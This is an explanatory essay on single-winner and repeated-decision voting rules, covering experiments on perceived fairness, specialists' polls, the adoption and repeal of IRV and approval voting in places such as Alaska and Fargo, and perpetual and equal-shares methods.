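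| Rule | Winner | Swaps that upset the result | Margin of victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | 0 | 4 ballots |
| IRV | C | 0 | 2 ballots |
| Borda | D | 18 (each causes a tie with E) | 1 ballot |
| Any Condorcet-consistent rule | E | 22 (each elects D) | 1 ballot |

Plurality is the most robust here, but it elects the option that 37 voters rank last. A rule that ignored the ballots and always elected A would be even more robust. Robustness is therefore useful mainly for comparing rules whose winners are similarly good. The Borda and Condorcet winners are less fragile than they look, because small errors only switch the winner between D and E, which both have broad support.

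The ranking of the rules by margin of victory can change with the profile. On Oakland's ballots, plurality would elect Resnick with a margin of 895 ballots, while maximin and IRV would elect Hutchinson with margins of 53 and 19. IRV's margin is the smallest because moving 19 first choices from Hutchinson to Manigo would eliminate Hutchinson and elect Resnick, without giving Resnick any more first choices.

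Random errors can also favour one side. *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* (2020) studies Australian Senate elections, in which some voters number many candidates individually. The longer the list, the more likely it is that a wrong digit invalidates the ballot, so candidates whose supporters write long lists lose more votes to errors. Repeated and missing numbers on Tasmanian ballots from 2016 suggest an error in about one digit in 200, though it is unclear from the data whether voters or scanners made the errors.

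### Explaining the result

Plurality results are easy to read because the totals show how far each loser was from winning. The instant-runoff (IRV) count in New York's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary took eight rounds. Maya Wiley was second in the first six, then was eliminated in the seventh, 12,204 votes behind Kathryn Garcia. The official table does not show whether Wiley would have beaten Eric Adams in the final round, but a table of head-to-head totals would. Calculating an exact margin of victory under IRV can also be very hard when there are many candidates. But the order of elimination is usually a good guide to how close candidates came to winning. *Simpler Than You Think* finds that the two matched, among candidates with a realistic chance, in 104 of 106 single-winner contests.

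Voters can struggle to predict the results of a rule even when its votes are easy to count. Levin and Nalebuff describe the 1966 Democratic primary for governor of Maryland, which George Mahoney, an ultraconservative, won with about 40 percent of the vote while two fairly liberal rivals split the rest. Many Democrats then voted Republican in the general election, and Spiro Agnew, later vice president, became governor. Many people believe that either of the two losing Democrats would have beaten Agnew. Primary voters only had to mark one name, but they needed to know how everyone else would vote to use that vote well.

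Most of this evidence comes from paper ballots in public elections. A committee that votes online can use a form that rejects invalid rankings and software that counts the votes immediately under any of these rules. For such a committee, the main question about simplicity is whether members can understand why an option won.

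## Experiments, public opinion surveys and polls of specialists

People's understanding of why an option won depends partly on what they regard as a good reason for it to win. Researchers study this by showing people the rankings of a group they don't belong to and asking which option the group should get. The answers are evidence of which results people find fair. Polls of specialists provide a different kind of evidence, because specialists also know how the rules behave.

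### Choosing for a group of strangers

Sertel and Kara (2003), in *Selecting a Social Choice Rule*, showed 288 students in Istanbul the rankings of seven imaginary voters over four options. The students had to say, from an impartial point of view, which option the group should adopt and which it should avoid. A computer had found profiles on which four rules each elect a different option. In one profile, three voters rank the options A C D B, two rank them B D A C, one ranks them C D B A and one ranks them D C B A. One of the four rules was the *majoritarian compromise*, which works like Bucklin. No option here has a majority of first choices, so the rule adds second choices and elects C, which five voters rank first or second.

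| Rule | Winner in the example | Students would adopt its winner (all profiles) | Students would avoid its winner (all profiles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | 10% | 39% |
| Two-round runoff | B | 2% | 54% |
| Majoritarian compromise | C | 43% | 4% |
| Borda | D | 45% | 3% |

Each student also saw one profile with all its rankings reversed, where the best and worst options should swap places. Among the students who answered both versions consistently, the majoritarian compromise led Borda by 55 percent to 35.

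None of these profiles had a Condorcet winner, so the study couldn't test Condorcet's principle. The same two researchers, Giritligil Kara and Sertel, tested it with 288 new students in *Does majoritarian approval matter in selecting a social choice rule?* (2005). In some seven-voter profiles, most voters ranked the Borda winner in the top half of their ballots, but fewer than half ranked the Condorcet winner there. For these profiles, 73 percent of students put the Borda winner first and 9 percent the Condorcet winner. When most voters ranked the Condorcet winner but not the Borda winner in the top half, 44 percent of students put the Borda winner first and 34 percent the Condorcet winner.

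In one profile of the first type, the Condorcet winner beats every rival by four votes to three, although four of the seven voters rank it third or last. Students seem to have judged options more by how high voters ranked them than by which rivals they could beat. About a quarter of the students deliberately added up Borda points on every profile.

The choices in both studies were hypothetical, and students received the same five dollars whatever they answered. In *Interpreting the Will of the People*, Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021) used choices that could have real consequences. They had 405 students in Zurich choose for groups of five online workers. Each option assigned five different tasks to the five workers. The students saw how each worker ranked the options but not who would do which task, so they couldn't impose their own tastes. One student in four had a real group, whose rankings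 appeared among invented ones, so any choice might take effect.

| Rankings of the five workers | A majority's first choice | Students who chose it | Students who chose another option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 C A B, 2 A B C | C | 13% | 86% chose A |
| 3 B A C, 1 A B C, 1 A C B | B | 37% | 63% chose A |
| 4 C B A, 1 A B C | C | 70% | 29% chose B |

In the first two cases, most students did not choose the option that three of the five workers ranked first. Even in the third, where four of the five workers agreed on their first choice, nearly three in ten students preferred the option that everybody ranked second.

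Ambuehl and Bernheim compared each student's choices on 17 profiles with the predictions of 22 rules to find the rule that fit best. With three options, scoring rules differ only in s, the points for second place when last place gets 0 and first place gets 1. It is 0 for plurality, ½ for Borda and 1 for *antiplurality*, which elects the option with the fewest last places. More than 60 percent of students best matched a rule with s above ½, which puts more weight on sparing people their last choice than on giving them their first. About 1 percent matched plurality. Fewer than 5 percent matched a Condorcet rule, or 11 percent if every possible way of resolving cycles counts as a Condorcet rule. For 42 percent of students, the assigned rule matched their choices on all 17 profiles.

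The layout of the rankings on the screen affected whether Borda or a rule close to antiplurality came first, so the exact value of s is less reliable than the general preference for compromise.

### Why a third option matters to people

One experiment bears directly on independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In the second profile in the table, 63 percent of students chose A over B. Ambuehl and Bernheim then made C unavailable but kept showing where each worker ranked it, and 57 percent still chose A. When they also deleted C from the rankings, so that two workers preferred A and three preferred B, 99 percent chose B.

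The workers' preferences between A and B were the same in all these versions. The students evidently treated C's position in each worker's ranking as a sign of how much that worker had at stake, as Maskin argues an observer should in his case for Borda. Anyone who defends IIA as common sense has to explain why most people abandon it when they can see the full rankings.

The preference for compromise also appeared in other settings and samples. Students who directed a donation to a Swiss political party were somewhat more majoritarian than when they assigned tasks, but most still chose compromises. Samples of 805 Americans and 712 Swedes, who allocated money among charities, gave very similar results. On two profiles designed to separate Condorcet rules from scoring rules, only 8 percent of the Americans and 6 percent of the Swedes chose the Condorcet winner both times. Respondents also compared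 two imaginary national leaders, and about 80 percent thought that a candidate most citizens could live with represented the people's will better than one whom citizens either loved or hated.

Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023), in *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria*, repeated the exercise with 423 members of Germany's state and federal parliaments, 16 percent of those they invited. The legislators, especially those from centrist parties, also put more weight on avoiding last choices than on granting first choices. Their choices did not differ significantly from those of a large public sample, but members of the public underestimated how much both legislators and other citizens favor compromise.

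### From a fair result to a voting rule

These findings are good evidence against plurality and a serious challenge to the view that a majority's favorite should always win. They are weaker evidence about which rule a group should vote under, because the people choosing could see the true rankings.

If the five workers in the first profile voted among themselves under Borda, honest ballots would elect A with 7 points, to 6 for C and 2 for B. If the three who prefer C moved A from second place to last, C would win with 6 points to B's 5 and A's 4. This strategic voting by the majority would defeat the compromise that 86 percent of students thought fair. In the 2024 revision of their paper, retitled *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, Ambuehl and Bernheim say that the principles that make manipulation hard give results that people find unappealing. IRV is the clearest case, since it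 resists manipulation well but often eliminates compromise candidates.

The students also had nothing to gain from the result, and a majority whose first choice loses to a compromise may judge that result less generously than an impartial stranger does. *Voting for Compromises* (Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier, 2021) reports three experiments with 5,820 people, in which groups could choose either selfish options or more equal and efficient ones. The plurality and rank-order systems now in use often led to selfish options, while approval voting and Borda favored equal or efficient ones and avoided extremes. So the voting rule can affect whether a group reaches the kind of result that impartial people prefer.

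### Twenty-two specialists and eighteen rules

In the summer of 2010, voting theorists at a workshop on voting power in Normandy voted on which rule their own towns should use to choose a mayor. Participants listed 18 rules, and 22 of them marked every rule they approved, while one abstained. *And the loser is... Plurality Voting* (Laslier, 2011) reports the results and includes statements from half the voters.

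| Rule | Approvals out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Approval voting | 15 |
| IRV (under its British name, the alternative vote) | 10 |
| Copeland | 9 |
| Kemeny | 8 |
| Two-round runoff; Coombs | 6 each |
| Maximin; majority judgment (highest median grade wins) | 5 each |
| Borda | 4 |
| Black | 3 |
| Score voting; Nanson | 2 each |
| Leximin (best worst grade wins); top cycle; uncovered set | 1 each |
| Plurality; Fishburn's rule; untrapped set | 0 |

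The top cycle, the uncovered set, the untrapped set and Fishburn's rule are Condorcet methods that can return several winners, which makes them awkward for electing a mayor. This problem does not explain plurality's poor showing.

Approval voting was the only rule that more than half the specialists approved, and it stayed first when Laslier analyzed the ballots in five other ways. IRV came second, but Copeland overtakes it if each voter has a single vote to share equally among the rules they approved. The ballots also contain more support for Condorcet rules than the table suggests. Four people approved both Copeland and Kemeny, so 13 of the 22 approved at least one of them, compared with 15 for approval voting.

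The vote has some obvious weaknesses:

- The rule under judgment also counted the votes. William Zwicker proposed using approval voting as a "conversational grenade" and was surprised that nobody objected.
- The list was improvised. One voter, Fuad Aleskerov, knew of more than 30 rules that could have been on it.
- Some participants pictured a whole town voting and others a city council, where the case for a complicated rule is much stronger.
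- Several voters came with a cause. Two campaigned for IRV in Britain, and others were known defenders of Condorcet.

Some ballots reflected more than the voter's opinion of the rules. Zwicker approved many rules, partly from indecision and partly to make plurality look bad. Laslier slightly preferred score voting to approval voting and expected approval voting to win, with IRV as its most likely challenger. Laslier approved only score voting and approval voting, as Laslier's own leader rule prescribes.

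Voters also meant different things by their marks. Hannu Nurmi wondered whether approving a rule meant supporting it or tolerating it. Nicolaus Tideman was startled by the result, because approval voting makes people choose between separating good candidates from bad ones and separating the best from the runners-up. He thought the poll was a reasonable way to start a discussion but wanted rankings and more time for a real decision.

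### Where the specialists disagreed

The participants' statements show that they agreed about plurality but disagreed about the purpose of an election. Dan Felsenthal approved only Copeland and Kemeny and put approval voting 16th of the 18 rules, two places below plurality. He holds that majority opinion should prevail and that it is impossible to compare how strongly different people feel. Laslier would elect A if 49 percent of voters strongly preferred A to B and 51 percent slightly preferred B. Florenz Plassmann replied that a minority with such strong preferences should be able to persuade some of the nearly indifferent voters before the vote, and that if it can't, the difference in intensity is probably smaller than it looks.

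Knowledge of voting theory helps answer questions such as how often a Condorcet winner exists, but it doesn't settle this dispute. Even on those questions, the specialists' recommendations depended on guesses about the electorate. William Gehrlein expected at most four candidates for mayor, and with so few there is nearly always a Condorcet winner to elect. Nicholas Miller defended plurality for most American general elections, where only two candidates matter, but favored approval voting for primaries and nonpartisan races.

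The lack of votes for plurality suggests only that people who had studied the alternatives, and who disagreed about nearly everything else, thought it a poor choice for a mayoral race with several candidates. The 15 votes for approval voting are weaker evidence, since some came from people who would have ranked another rule first.

Two later polls were also small, and both probably drew mainly on enthusiasts who chose to take part. In 2024, 11 members of a mailing list on election methods ranked rules for public elections. Electowiki's *Method evaluation poll 2024* puts ranked pairs first, with approval voting not far behind and IRV and plurality near the bottom. The Center for Election Science, which promotes approval voting, ran an undated web poll, *Which single-winner voting methods do you approve of?*, that received 23 ballots. Approval voting got 19 approvals, IRV 7, Condorcet methods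 4 and plurality 1. Each poll's winner was the sort of rule its community already favored, so the two polls add little to the 2010 vote except another poor result for plurality.

### The ballot, the result and the count

Many of the specialists chose approval voting because they thought voters would find it simple, but they disagreed about what voters find simple. Vincent Merlin called IRV easy to explain, while Maurice Salles doubted that nearly all voters would understand it and Antoinette Baujard rejected it for lack of transparency. How simple voters find a rule depends on which part of an election they have in mind.

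Voters' liking for a ballot does not settle which rule to adopt. Baujard ran field experiments in France in which ordinary voters tried other ballots. Most were frustrated by ballots that gave them little room for nuance, and many spontaneously preferred score voting, asking for negative grades or a wider scale. Baujard would also have preferred score voting in an ideal world, but approved only approval voting, because people attach different meanings to the same grade and those who know how to exaggerate gain more influence than those who don't. The experiments gave evidence of how voters wanted to express themselves, but little evidence of whether they would accept a winner chosen that way, because the trial ballots did not decide an election.

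Trust in the count is a separate matter. Baujard wanted citizens to be able to take part in counting. Miller thought most American voters would expect vote totals in the next day's newspaper, which Copeland's rule doesn't provide. Tideman put a rule's ability to gain voters' trust first among the criteria for choosing one, and said that measuring it would take psychological methods as well as logic. A counting mistake can damage this trust even among people who like the ballot, as New York's withdrawn tally in 2021 could easily have done.

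Acceptance of the result is the hardest of these attitudes to measure, because it probably depends on who won. In a survey after a single election, high approval of the rule may only mean that the winner was popular. Researchers can separate the two by comparing the losing side's answers under different rules, or by asking people before they know whom a rule will favor. Ambuehl and Bernheim took the second approach by hiding what the options were. Their results therefore show what people find fair when they have nothing at stake, but not how much of that support would remain after their side lost.

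A group choosing its own rule can use the method of these studies. Its members are likely to learn more from a few profiles on which the rules disagree than from the rules' names and descriptions, since a rule that sounds fair can produce a winner they would reject. They should look at the profiles with the options' names removed, before anyone knows which rule would help them, and then ask how each rule would work once members started voting strategically.

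## Places and societies that adopted or repealed a rule

Most groups change their voting rule after learning whom the old one helped, so their decisions are poor evidence of what an impartial person would find fair. The decisions do show what happens to a rule once people start losing elections under it.

### Alaska

In 1994 a Democrat won Alaska's governorship after the Republican and an Alaskan Independence Party candidate split the conservative vote. Republicans, with support from Senator John McCain of Arizona, then backed a measure to adopt instant-runoff voting (IRV). The League of Women Voters opposed it on the principle of one person, one vote, and voters rejected it in 2002.

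In 2020 Alaska voters passed a new initiative by 174,032 votes to 170,251, after its supporters outspent its opponents by more than ten to one. It established a primary in which candidates of all parties compete and the top four advance, a general election by instant-runoff voting (IRV), and stricter disclosure of political donations. The Democrat Mary Peltola won the first election under the new system, the special House election of August 2022, although the Republican Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner. The open primary also spared Lisa Murkowski, a centrist Republican senator, a primary decided by Republican voters alone. Many Republicans turned against the system.

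A measure to repeal Alaska's ranked choice voting failed in November 2024 by 743 votes, 160,973 to 160,230. The Alaska Republican Party requested a recount, which confirmed the outcome, according to the Alaska Lieutenant Governor's office's *Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom announces completion of Ballot Measure 2 recount* (2024). Alaska Public Media's *Ranked choice repeal ballot measure now failing by just 45 votes* (2024) reports that the campaign against repeal had raised nearly $14 million, mostly from outside the state, and outspent the other side by 100 to one. With a margin that small, the money could easily have decided the vote.

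Alaska voters rejected a second attempt to repeal ranked-choice voting in November 2026, by a wider margin than the first. The count on 13 November was 53.52 percent against repeal and 46.48 percent in favor, a lead of 18,655 votes (Percival, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*, 2026). With all votes counted, the result was 54 to 46 (Huang, *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections*, 2026). The state certified the election on 23 November (Alaska Beacon, *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results*, 2026).

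The arguments had changed little. According to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Alaska voters reject ballot measure seeking to repeal open primaries* (2026), supporters said the system gave voters more choice, made candidates seek broader support and moderated the legislature, which bipartisan coalitions have led in recent years. Opponents, including Donald Trump, called it confusing. They also complained of manipulation, in a year when two candidates named Dan Sullivan ran for the Senate.

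The rise in the vote against repeal from 50.1 to 54 percent is hard to attribute to IRV's popularity alone, because the 2026 measure would also have abolished the donation rules and Alaska's Democrats had a good year, winning the governorship and the Senate seat. But the vote against repeal was larger than any statewide candidate's, so some of it must have come from people who didn't vote for the winning Democrats. By then both parties had won under IRV. Murkowski had kept her Senate seat, and Begich had taken the House seat from Peltola in 2024.

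Confusion was probably not the main motive of Alaska's repeal voters. Huang, who writes for FairVote, cites a 2024 survey in which 84 percent of Alaskan voters called ranked-choice voting simple. Just under 50 percent voted for repeal that year. If the survey was representative, at most 16 percent of voters disagreed that the rule was simple, so at least two thirds of the repeal voters thought it was.

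### Burlington

Burlington, Vermont, adopted IRV in 2005 with 64 percent of the vote, repealed it in 2010 with 52 percent, and brought it back in 2021, again with 64 percent. The repeal followed the 2009 mayoral election, which Bob Kiss won although a majority preferred Andy Montroll to him. Academics described the paradoxes soon after the count, but the repeal campaign relied more on the simpler complaint that Kurt Wright had the most first choices and lost. By then Kiss was also unpopular because of losses at the city's telecommunications company.

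The rule that Burlington restored in 2010 would not have elected Montroll, the Condorcet winner, in 2009. Under it, a candidate needs 40 percent to win outright, and otherwise the top two meet in a separate runoff. Wright had only 37 percent with three candidates left in that year's count, so he would have faced Kiss in a runoff and Montroll would have been eliminated, as he was under IRV.

The 2021 vote restored IRV for city council elections only. Two years later voters extended it to the mayor's office, and the city elected a mayor with it in 2024.

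### Britain's referendum

On 5 May 2011, the United Kingdom held a referendum on replacing plurality with IRV for elections to the House of Commons. The referendum was a bargain between the Conservatives, who wanted to keep plurality, and the Liberal Democrats, their partners in a new coalition government, who wanted proportional representation. Nick Clegg, the Liberal Democrat leader, had called IRV "a miserable little compromise" a year earlier. Turnout was 42 percent, and 67.9 percent voted against IRV.

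The Yes campaign argued that members of parliament should need the support of most of their voters. The No campaign called the system complicated and put its cost at £250 million, about half for counting machines, although Australia counts the same kind of ballot by hand. It also associated the change with Clegg, who had become very unpopular.

From 2000, English voters elected mayors by the supplementary vote, in which voters mark a first and a second choice and the top two candidates go into an immediate runoff. The Conservative government replaced it with plurality in 2022, citing the 2011 referendum as a reason. In 2025 a Labour government introduced a bill to restore the supplementary vote.

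### Approval voting in Fargo and St. Louis

Both American cities that adopted approval voting did so after a candidate won with a small share of the vote. In Fargo, North Dakota, a candidate won a city commission seat in 2015 with 22 percent of the vote. Voters approved the new rule in 2018 by about 64 percent to 36, after a campaign that the Center for Election Science helped fund. The city used it in 2020, 2022 and 2024.

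The state, not Fargo's voters, ended the city's use of approval voting. The legislature passed a ban on ranked-choice and approval voting in 2023, but Governor Doug Burgum vetoed it, and the Senate failed to override the veto. Burgum's successor, Kelly Armstrong, signed a similar ban in 2025. Must Read Alaska's *North Dakota is 15th state to ban ranked-choice voting* quotes Armstrong's case for a "consistent, efficient and easy-to-understand voter experience" statewide. Approval voting is about as easy to understand as plurality, so only the consistency argument has much force against Fargo, and it would apply equally to any city that tried a new voting rule.

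In St. Louis, Missouri, the 2017 Democratic mayoral primary in practice decided the election, and Lyda Krewson won it with 32 percent of the vote. In 2020, 68 percent of voters voted for a nonpartisan primary that uses approval voting and sends the top two candidates to a general election. Tishaura Jones beat Cara Spencer under this system in 2021 and lost to her in 2025.

In 2024, 68 percent of Missouri's voters approved an amendment that banned ranking candidates and limited each voter to one vote per race, but exempted the system St. Louis already had. The amendment also restricted voting to citizens, which was already state law, so the result doesn't measure support for the voting-rule changes alone.

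### Nineteen state bans

*Map shows where each state stands on ranked choice voting* (Skinner, 2026) lists 19 states that ban ranked-choice voting. The most recent is Ohio, whose governor signed a ban in March 2026. Six states passed bans in 2024 and six more in 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio becomes second state this year to ban ranked-choice voting* (2026). Republicans held both legislative chambers in all 19 states at the time, and the governorship in all but Kansas and Kentucky.

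Most of these states are banning ranked ballots without ever having used them. *Where will ranked choice voting be used in the 2026 elections?* (Oberstaedt and Huang, 2026) reports that only Alaska, Maine, ten cities and two counties planned to use ranked ballots in November 2026. In Ohio, one supporter of the ban argued that counting ranked ballots would require costly updates to voting machines and new machines in some counties. An opponent asked why the state should discourage towns from trying a system that might suit them better. The state constitution lets Ohio's cities choose their own rules, so under Ohio Revised Code's *Ranked choice voting prohibited* (2026), a city or county that approves ranked-choice voting loses its payments from the state's local government fund.

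Vice President JD Vance argued for a ban on IRV by telling reporters that "the person who wins the most votes should win." Like an axiom, this is a principle about fair results, and it amounts to plurality rule. A supporter of IRV can reply that the candidate with the most first choices may still lose to a rival head-to-head, as Wright did to Kiss.

Support for ranked choice voting divides by party, but the evidence for the size of the divide is limited. University of Illinois IGPA's *Report Explores Partisan Preferences Toward Ranked Choice Voting* compares referendums in eight states in 2024 and finds a correlation of 0.66 between Trump's share of the vote and opposition to the rule. With only eight states, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.93. Adding five municipalities strengthens the correlation. The divide is clearer in state legislatures, where nearly all Republicans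 supported most of the bans and nearly all Democrats opposed them.

Democrats haven't always welcomed ranked-choice voting either. In 11 of the 13 places, opposition was higher than Trump's vote share would predict. Griffiths (2026) reports in *DNC Could Ban Ranked Choice Voting in 2028* that in July 2026 the Democratic National Committee was considering a rule for its 2028 presidential primaries that would allocate delegates by first choices alone, even where state law provides for ranked ballots.

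### Societies and software projects

The Mathematical Association of America, the American Statistical Association and the Institute of Management Sciences all adopted approval voting in the 1980s, when Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn were promoting it. Scientific societies can change their rules without a legislature or a national campaign, and the members of these three were unusually likely to know the theory.

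The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) adopted approval voting in 1987. Its board worried that several official candidates for president might split the vote and let in a dissident who had reached the ballot by petition. Approval voting reduces that risk because members can support every official candidate. The board dropped the rule in 2002. Its executive director told the political scientist Steven Brams that few members were using it, meaning that few approved more than one candidate, and that the society no longer needed it.

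Students and alumni at Dartmouth College also adopted approval voting and later gave it up. In the 2014 and 2016 elections for student president, more than 80 percent of voters approved only one candidate, and students went back to plurality before the 2017 election. When nearly everyone approves only one candidate, approval voting usually elects the plurality winner, so voters have little reason to defend it. The alumni used approval voting to choose trustees, and petition candidates won several of those elections against the official nominees. In 2009 the alumni voted 82 percent to 18 to repeal it.

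Condorcet-consistent rules have lasted longest in technical communities. Debian, a volunteer project that develops a free operating system, has used one since it adopted its constitution in 1998. In 2003 its developers replaced a flawed counting procedure with the Schulze method under the name "Clone Proof Schwartz Sequential Dropping", in which "Clone Proof" refers to an axiom, independence of clones. They still use it to elect their leader and settle disputes, and each ballot includes an option to reject all the others. The core developers of the programming language Python used a Condorcet vote in 2018 to choose their system of government. They said they chose this method because it let voters rank the proposals, suited a search for consensus and had clearly won an approval poll among the developers.

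An organization with technical members may still abandon the Schulze method. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used it for board elections in 2008, 2009 and 2011, then switched to ballots on which voters support or oppose each candidate.

### Why rules last or fall

| Place or body | Rule | Adoption | Challenge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | IRV after a top-four primary | 2020, 50.6% | Repeal votes in 2024 and 2026 | Kept with 50.1%, then about 54% |
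| Burlington | IRV | 2005, 64% | Repeal vote in 2010 | Repealed with 52%, restored in 2021 |
| United Kingdom | IRV | Never adopted | Referendum in 2011 | Rejected with 67.9% |
| Fargo | Approval voting | 2018, 64% | State ban in 2025 | Ended |
| St. Louis | Approval primary, then top two | 2020, 68% | State ban in 2024 | Exempt, still in use |
| IEEE | Approval voting | 1987, by its board | Board decision in 2002 | Dropped |
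| Debian | Condorcet-consistent, now Schulze | 1998, in its constitution | Revision in 2003 | Still in use |

Places most often adopt or repeal a voting rule after a single result that many people disliked. Fargo and St. Louis changed their rules after plurality winners received 22 and 32 percent of the vote, and Burlington's repeal of IRV and Alaska's first attempt to repeal it each followed one IRV election. Levin and Nalebuff remark that people judge a voting system by its likely effect on the status quo. This fits Alaska, where Republicans favored IRV when it would have helped them and opposed it after it seemed to hurt them. Similarly, Australia's conservative government introduced IRV in 1918 after two conservative candidates split the vote in a by-election and let Labor win. The rule has lasted for more than a century, probably because conservative parties still need second-choice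 votes from each other's supporters.

Self-interest explains the Fargo ban less well, since the city's elections are nonpartisan and the ban didn't obviously help either party there. The outcome depended on who had the power to change the rule. The state legislature could ban it even though about 64 percent of Fargo's voters had supported it, and IEEE's board could drop its rule without a vote of the members.

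People raise cost and confusion in nearly every public campaign, often without much evidence, but they rarely mention formal axioms. Apart from Debian, none of these groups named an axiom as its main reason. Informal versions of the axioms are common, though. People who complain about spoilers are asking that the winner not change when a losing candidate withdraws, and people who demand majority support are close to Condorcet's principle. A group that wants to persuade its members should probably give an example of a spoiler without naming the axiom.

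### How much so few cases can support

According to Ballotpedia's *Ranked choice voting on the ballot*, voters in eight states had decided only 12 state measures on ranked-choice voting by 2025, ten of them proposals to adopt it. The places that adopted a new rule are not a random sample, because most had just had a bad experience with plurality, and many could put a measure on the ballot and had money from national reform groups. Plurality itself is rarely put to a vote, so its persistence is weak evidence that voters prefer it.

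The cases also aren't independent, because the same parties and donors appear in several states. Alaska and Missouri voted on measures that combined the voting rule with other changes. A tally of rules kept and repealed would be misleading too, because some of the votes were close. If 372 Alaskans had switched sides in 2024 and about 150 people in Burlington had done so in 2010, Alaska would have repealed IRV and Burlington would have kept it. Anyone explaining why IRV suits a state but not a small city would then have to explain the reverse.

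A single case can still disprove a general claim. Fargo shows that a rule can be lost even when local voters like it, and Burlington shows that a repeal can be reversed. Nobody can yet say which rule lasts longest, because only two American cities have used approval voting and no government has used the Schulze method for its public elections.

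## Many decisions taken by the same voters

Debian's developers have settled disputes under the same kind of rule since 1998, and most groups also keep a voting rule for years. The evidence so far mostly concerns single elections, but a rule that is sound for each decision can still treat some members badly over a long series.

Suppose ten committee members vote on ten yes-or-no issues, and the same six always oppose the same four. Majority rule is hard to fault on any one issue, since it is the only rule that satisfies May's axioms. But the six win all ten votes, whereas a proportional division would give them six and the others four. A bloc can dominate without being a majority. *Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) describes friends who choose a restaurant every week. If a third of them always want the same pizzeria and the rest can't agree on an alternative, the group goes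 there every week, even if the other two thirds hate it.

### The Rae-Taylor theorem

In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae proposed judging a rule by its *responsiveness* to each voter, the probability that the result matches what that voter wants. By the Rae-Taylor theorem, named after Rae and Michael Taylor, majority rule maximizes average responsiveness when each issue has two options. Majority rule satisfies the larger side on every issue, so no other rule can satisfy more voters on any single issue or in total across all of them.

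Suppose five voters each independently take either side of an issue with equal probability. Under majority rule, each voter gets the outcome they prefer 69 percent of the time. If one voter is a dictator, the average across all five falls to 60 percent, and if any change requires unanimous consent, it falls to 53 percent.

Majority rule gives voters the highest average number of wins whatever the distribution of preferences, as Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) explain in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, although the theorem is often presented as a result about voters whose positions are independent from one issue to the next. Even in the committee of ten, members win an average of six issues under majority rule and 5.2 under the proportional division. Applying the average to each voter requires a further assumption. If every voter is equally likely to hold any position, each voter's chance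 of winning equals the average. If positions are also independent across issues, wins and losses even out over time.

A group can check its voting records for a lasting minority. If 101 members took sides at random on 100 issues, each would win about 54 times, and hardly any would win fewer than 40. Members who win much less often than that probably belong to a lasting minority.

When blocs are permanent, the case for majority rule depends on how much each additional win is worth. Under majority rule, someone who doesn't yet know which bloc they will join has a 60% chance of ten wins and a 40% chance of none. They can therefore expect six wins, compared with 5.2 under the proportional division, so majority rule is better if a tenth win is worth as much as the first. But if the first win is worth 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, majority rule has an expected value of 1.76 and the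 proportional division 2.30. *Proportional approval voting*, which the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, chooses the series of decisions that maximizes the voters' total score on this scale. In the committee, it gives the larger bloc six wins and the smaller bloc four.

Nakada and colleagues ask what a group can guarantee when it doesn't know how preferences are distributed. They require at minimum that, under every distribution the group considers possible, at least one voter gets the result they prefer more than half the time. If nobody does, the group would do at least as well by reversing every result. When any distribution is possible, only weighted majority rules that never produce a tie meet this requirement. If the number of voters is also odd and the rule treats them equally, only simple majority rule does. A two-thirds rule fails, for example, when five of nine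 voters want change on every issue and each voter is equally likely to be among the five. The rule blocks every change, so each voter gets the result they prefer only four times in nine.

This is a good argument against supermajority rules. But a single successful voter is enough to pass the test, so the test does not protect the four committee members who always lose.

### Weights that rise with each defeat

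Perpetual voting rules take past decisions into account. Martin Lackner proposed them in *Perpetual Voting* (2020) and recommended two, including *Perpetual Consensus*. Under this rule, voters approve options as in approval voting. Each voter starts with a weight of 1, and the option whose supporters have the highest total weight wins. Everyone's weight then rises by 1, and the winning option's supporters together lose as many points as there are voters, split equally among them. Voters whose weight is zero or less don't count until it is positive again.

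Lackner's example is five friends who have dinner together every week. Three always want French food and two always want Indian.

| Week | Weight of each French supporter | Weight of each Indian supporter | Total for French | Total for Indian | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | French |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Indian |
| 3 | 4/3 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 | French |
| 4 | 2/3 | 3/2 | 2 | 3 | Indian |
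| 5 | 5/3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | French |

After the fifth week every weight is back at 1. The method doesn't require fixed blocs or a fixed topic, so the friends could vote on a film one week and a holiday the next.

Lackner tests such rules against three axioms. *Simple proportionality* requires the split in this example, three weeks to two. *Bounded dry spells* requires that no voter lose more than some fixed number of decisions in a row. *Independence of uncontroversial decisions* requires that adding a vote on which everyone agrees never change the other results.

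The last axiom prevents people from changing the result of a contested vote by holding unanimous votes first. Under a simpler rule, a voter who has won s times has a weight of 1/(1+s). After a French dinner in the first week, Indian food would win the second by 2 to 1.5. If the friends first hold two votes on which they all agree, the weights fall to 1/4 for each French supporter and 1/3 for each Indian supporter, and French food wins again by 0.75 to 0.67. Under Perpetual Consensus, a unanimous vote leaves all weights unchanged, because each voter loses exactly the point they gain.

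In a second paper, *Perpetual Voting*, Lackner and Maly (2021) prove that simple rules, whose weights depend only on each voter's number of wins or only on the number of losses, can satisfy at most one of the three axioms. Perpetual Consensus satisfies all three, but with 20 voters it is only proven to prevent a voter from losing 115 times in a row. *Perpetual Reset*, which returns each winner's weight to 1 and adds 1 to each loser's, prevents 38 losses in a row but is not proportional.

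### Equal budgets

The *method of equal shares* gives every voter the same budget for the whole series. Every decision has the same price, set so that the combined budgets exactly cover the series. Supporters of an option split its price, and the option that costs its supporters least per head wins. In the committee of ten, each member has a budget of 1 and each decision costs 1. The six pay 1/6 each and win the first six issues, which uses up their budgets. The other four then pay 1/4 each for the last four.

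The group must therefore know in advance how many decisions it will take. A rule based on the work of the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén removes this requirement by giving voters their money gradually (*A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities*, 2026). The blocs then take turns instead of the larger one going first.

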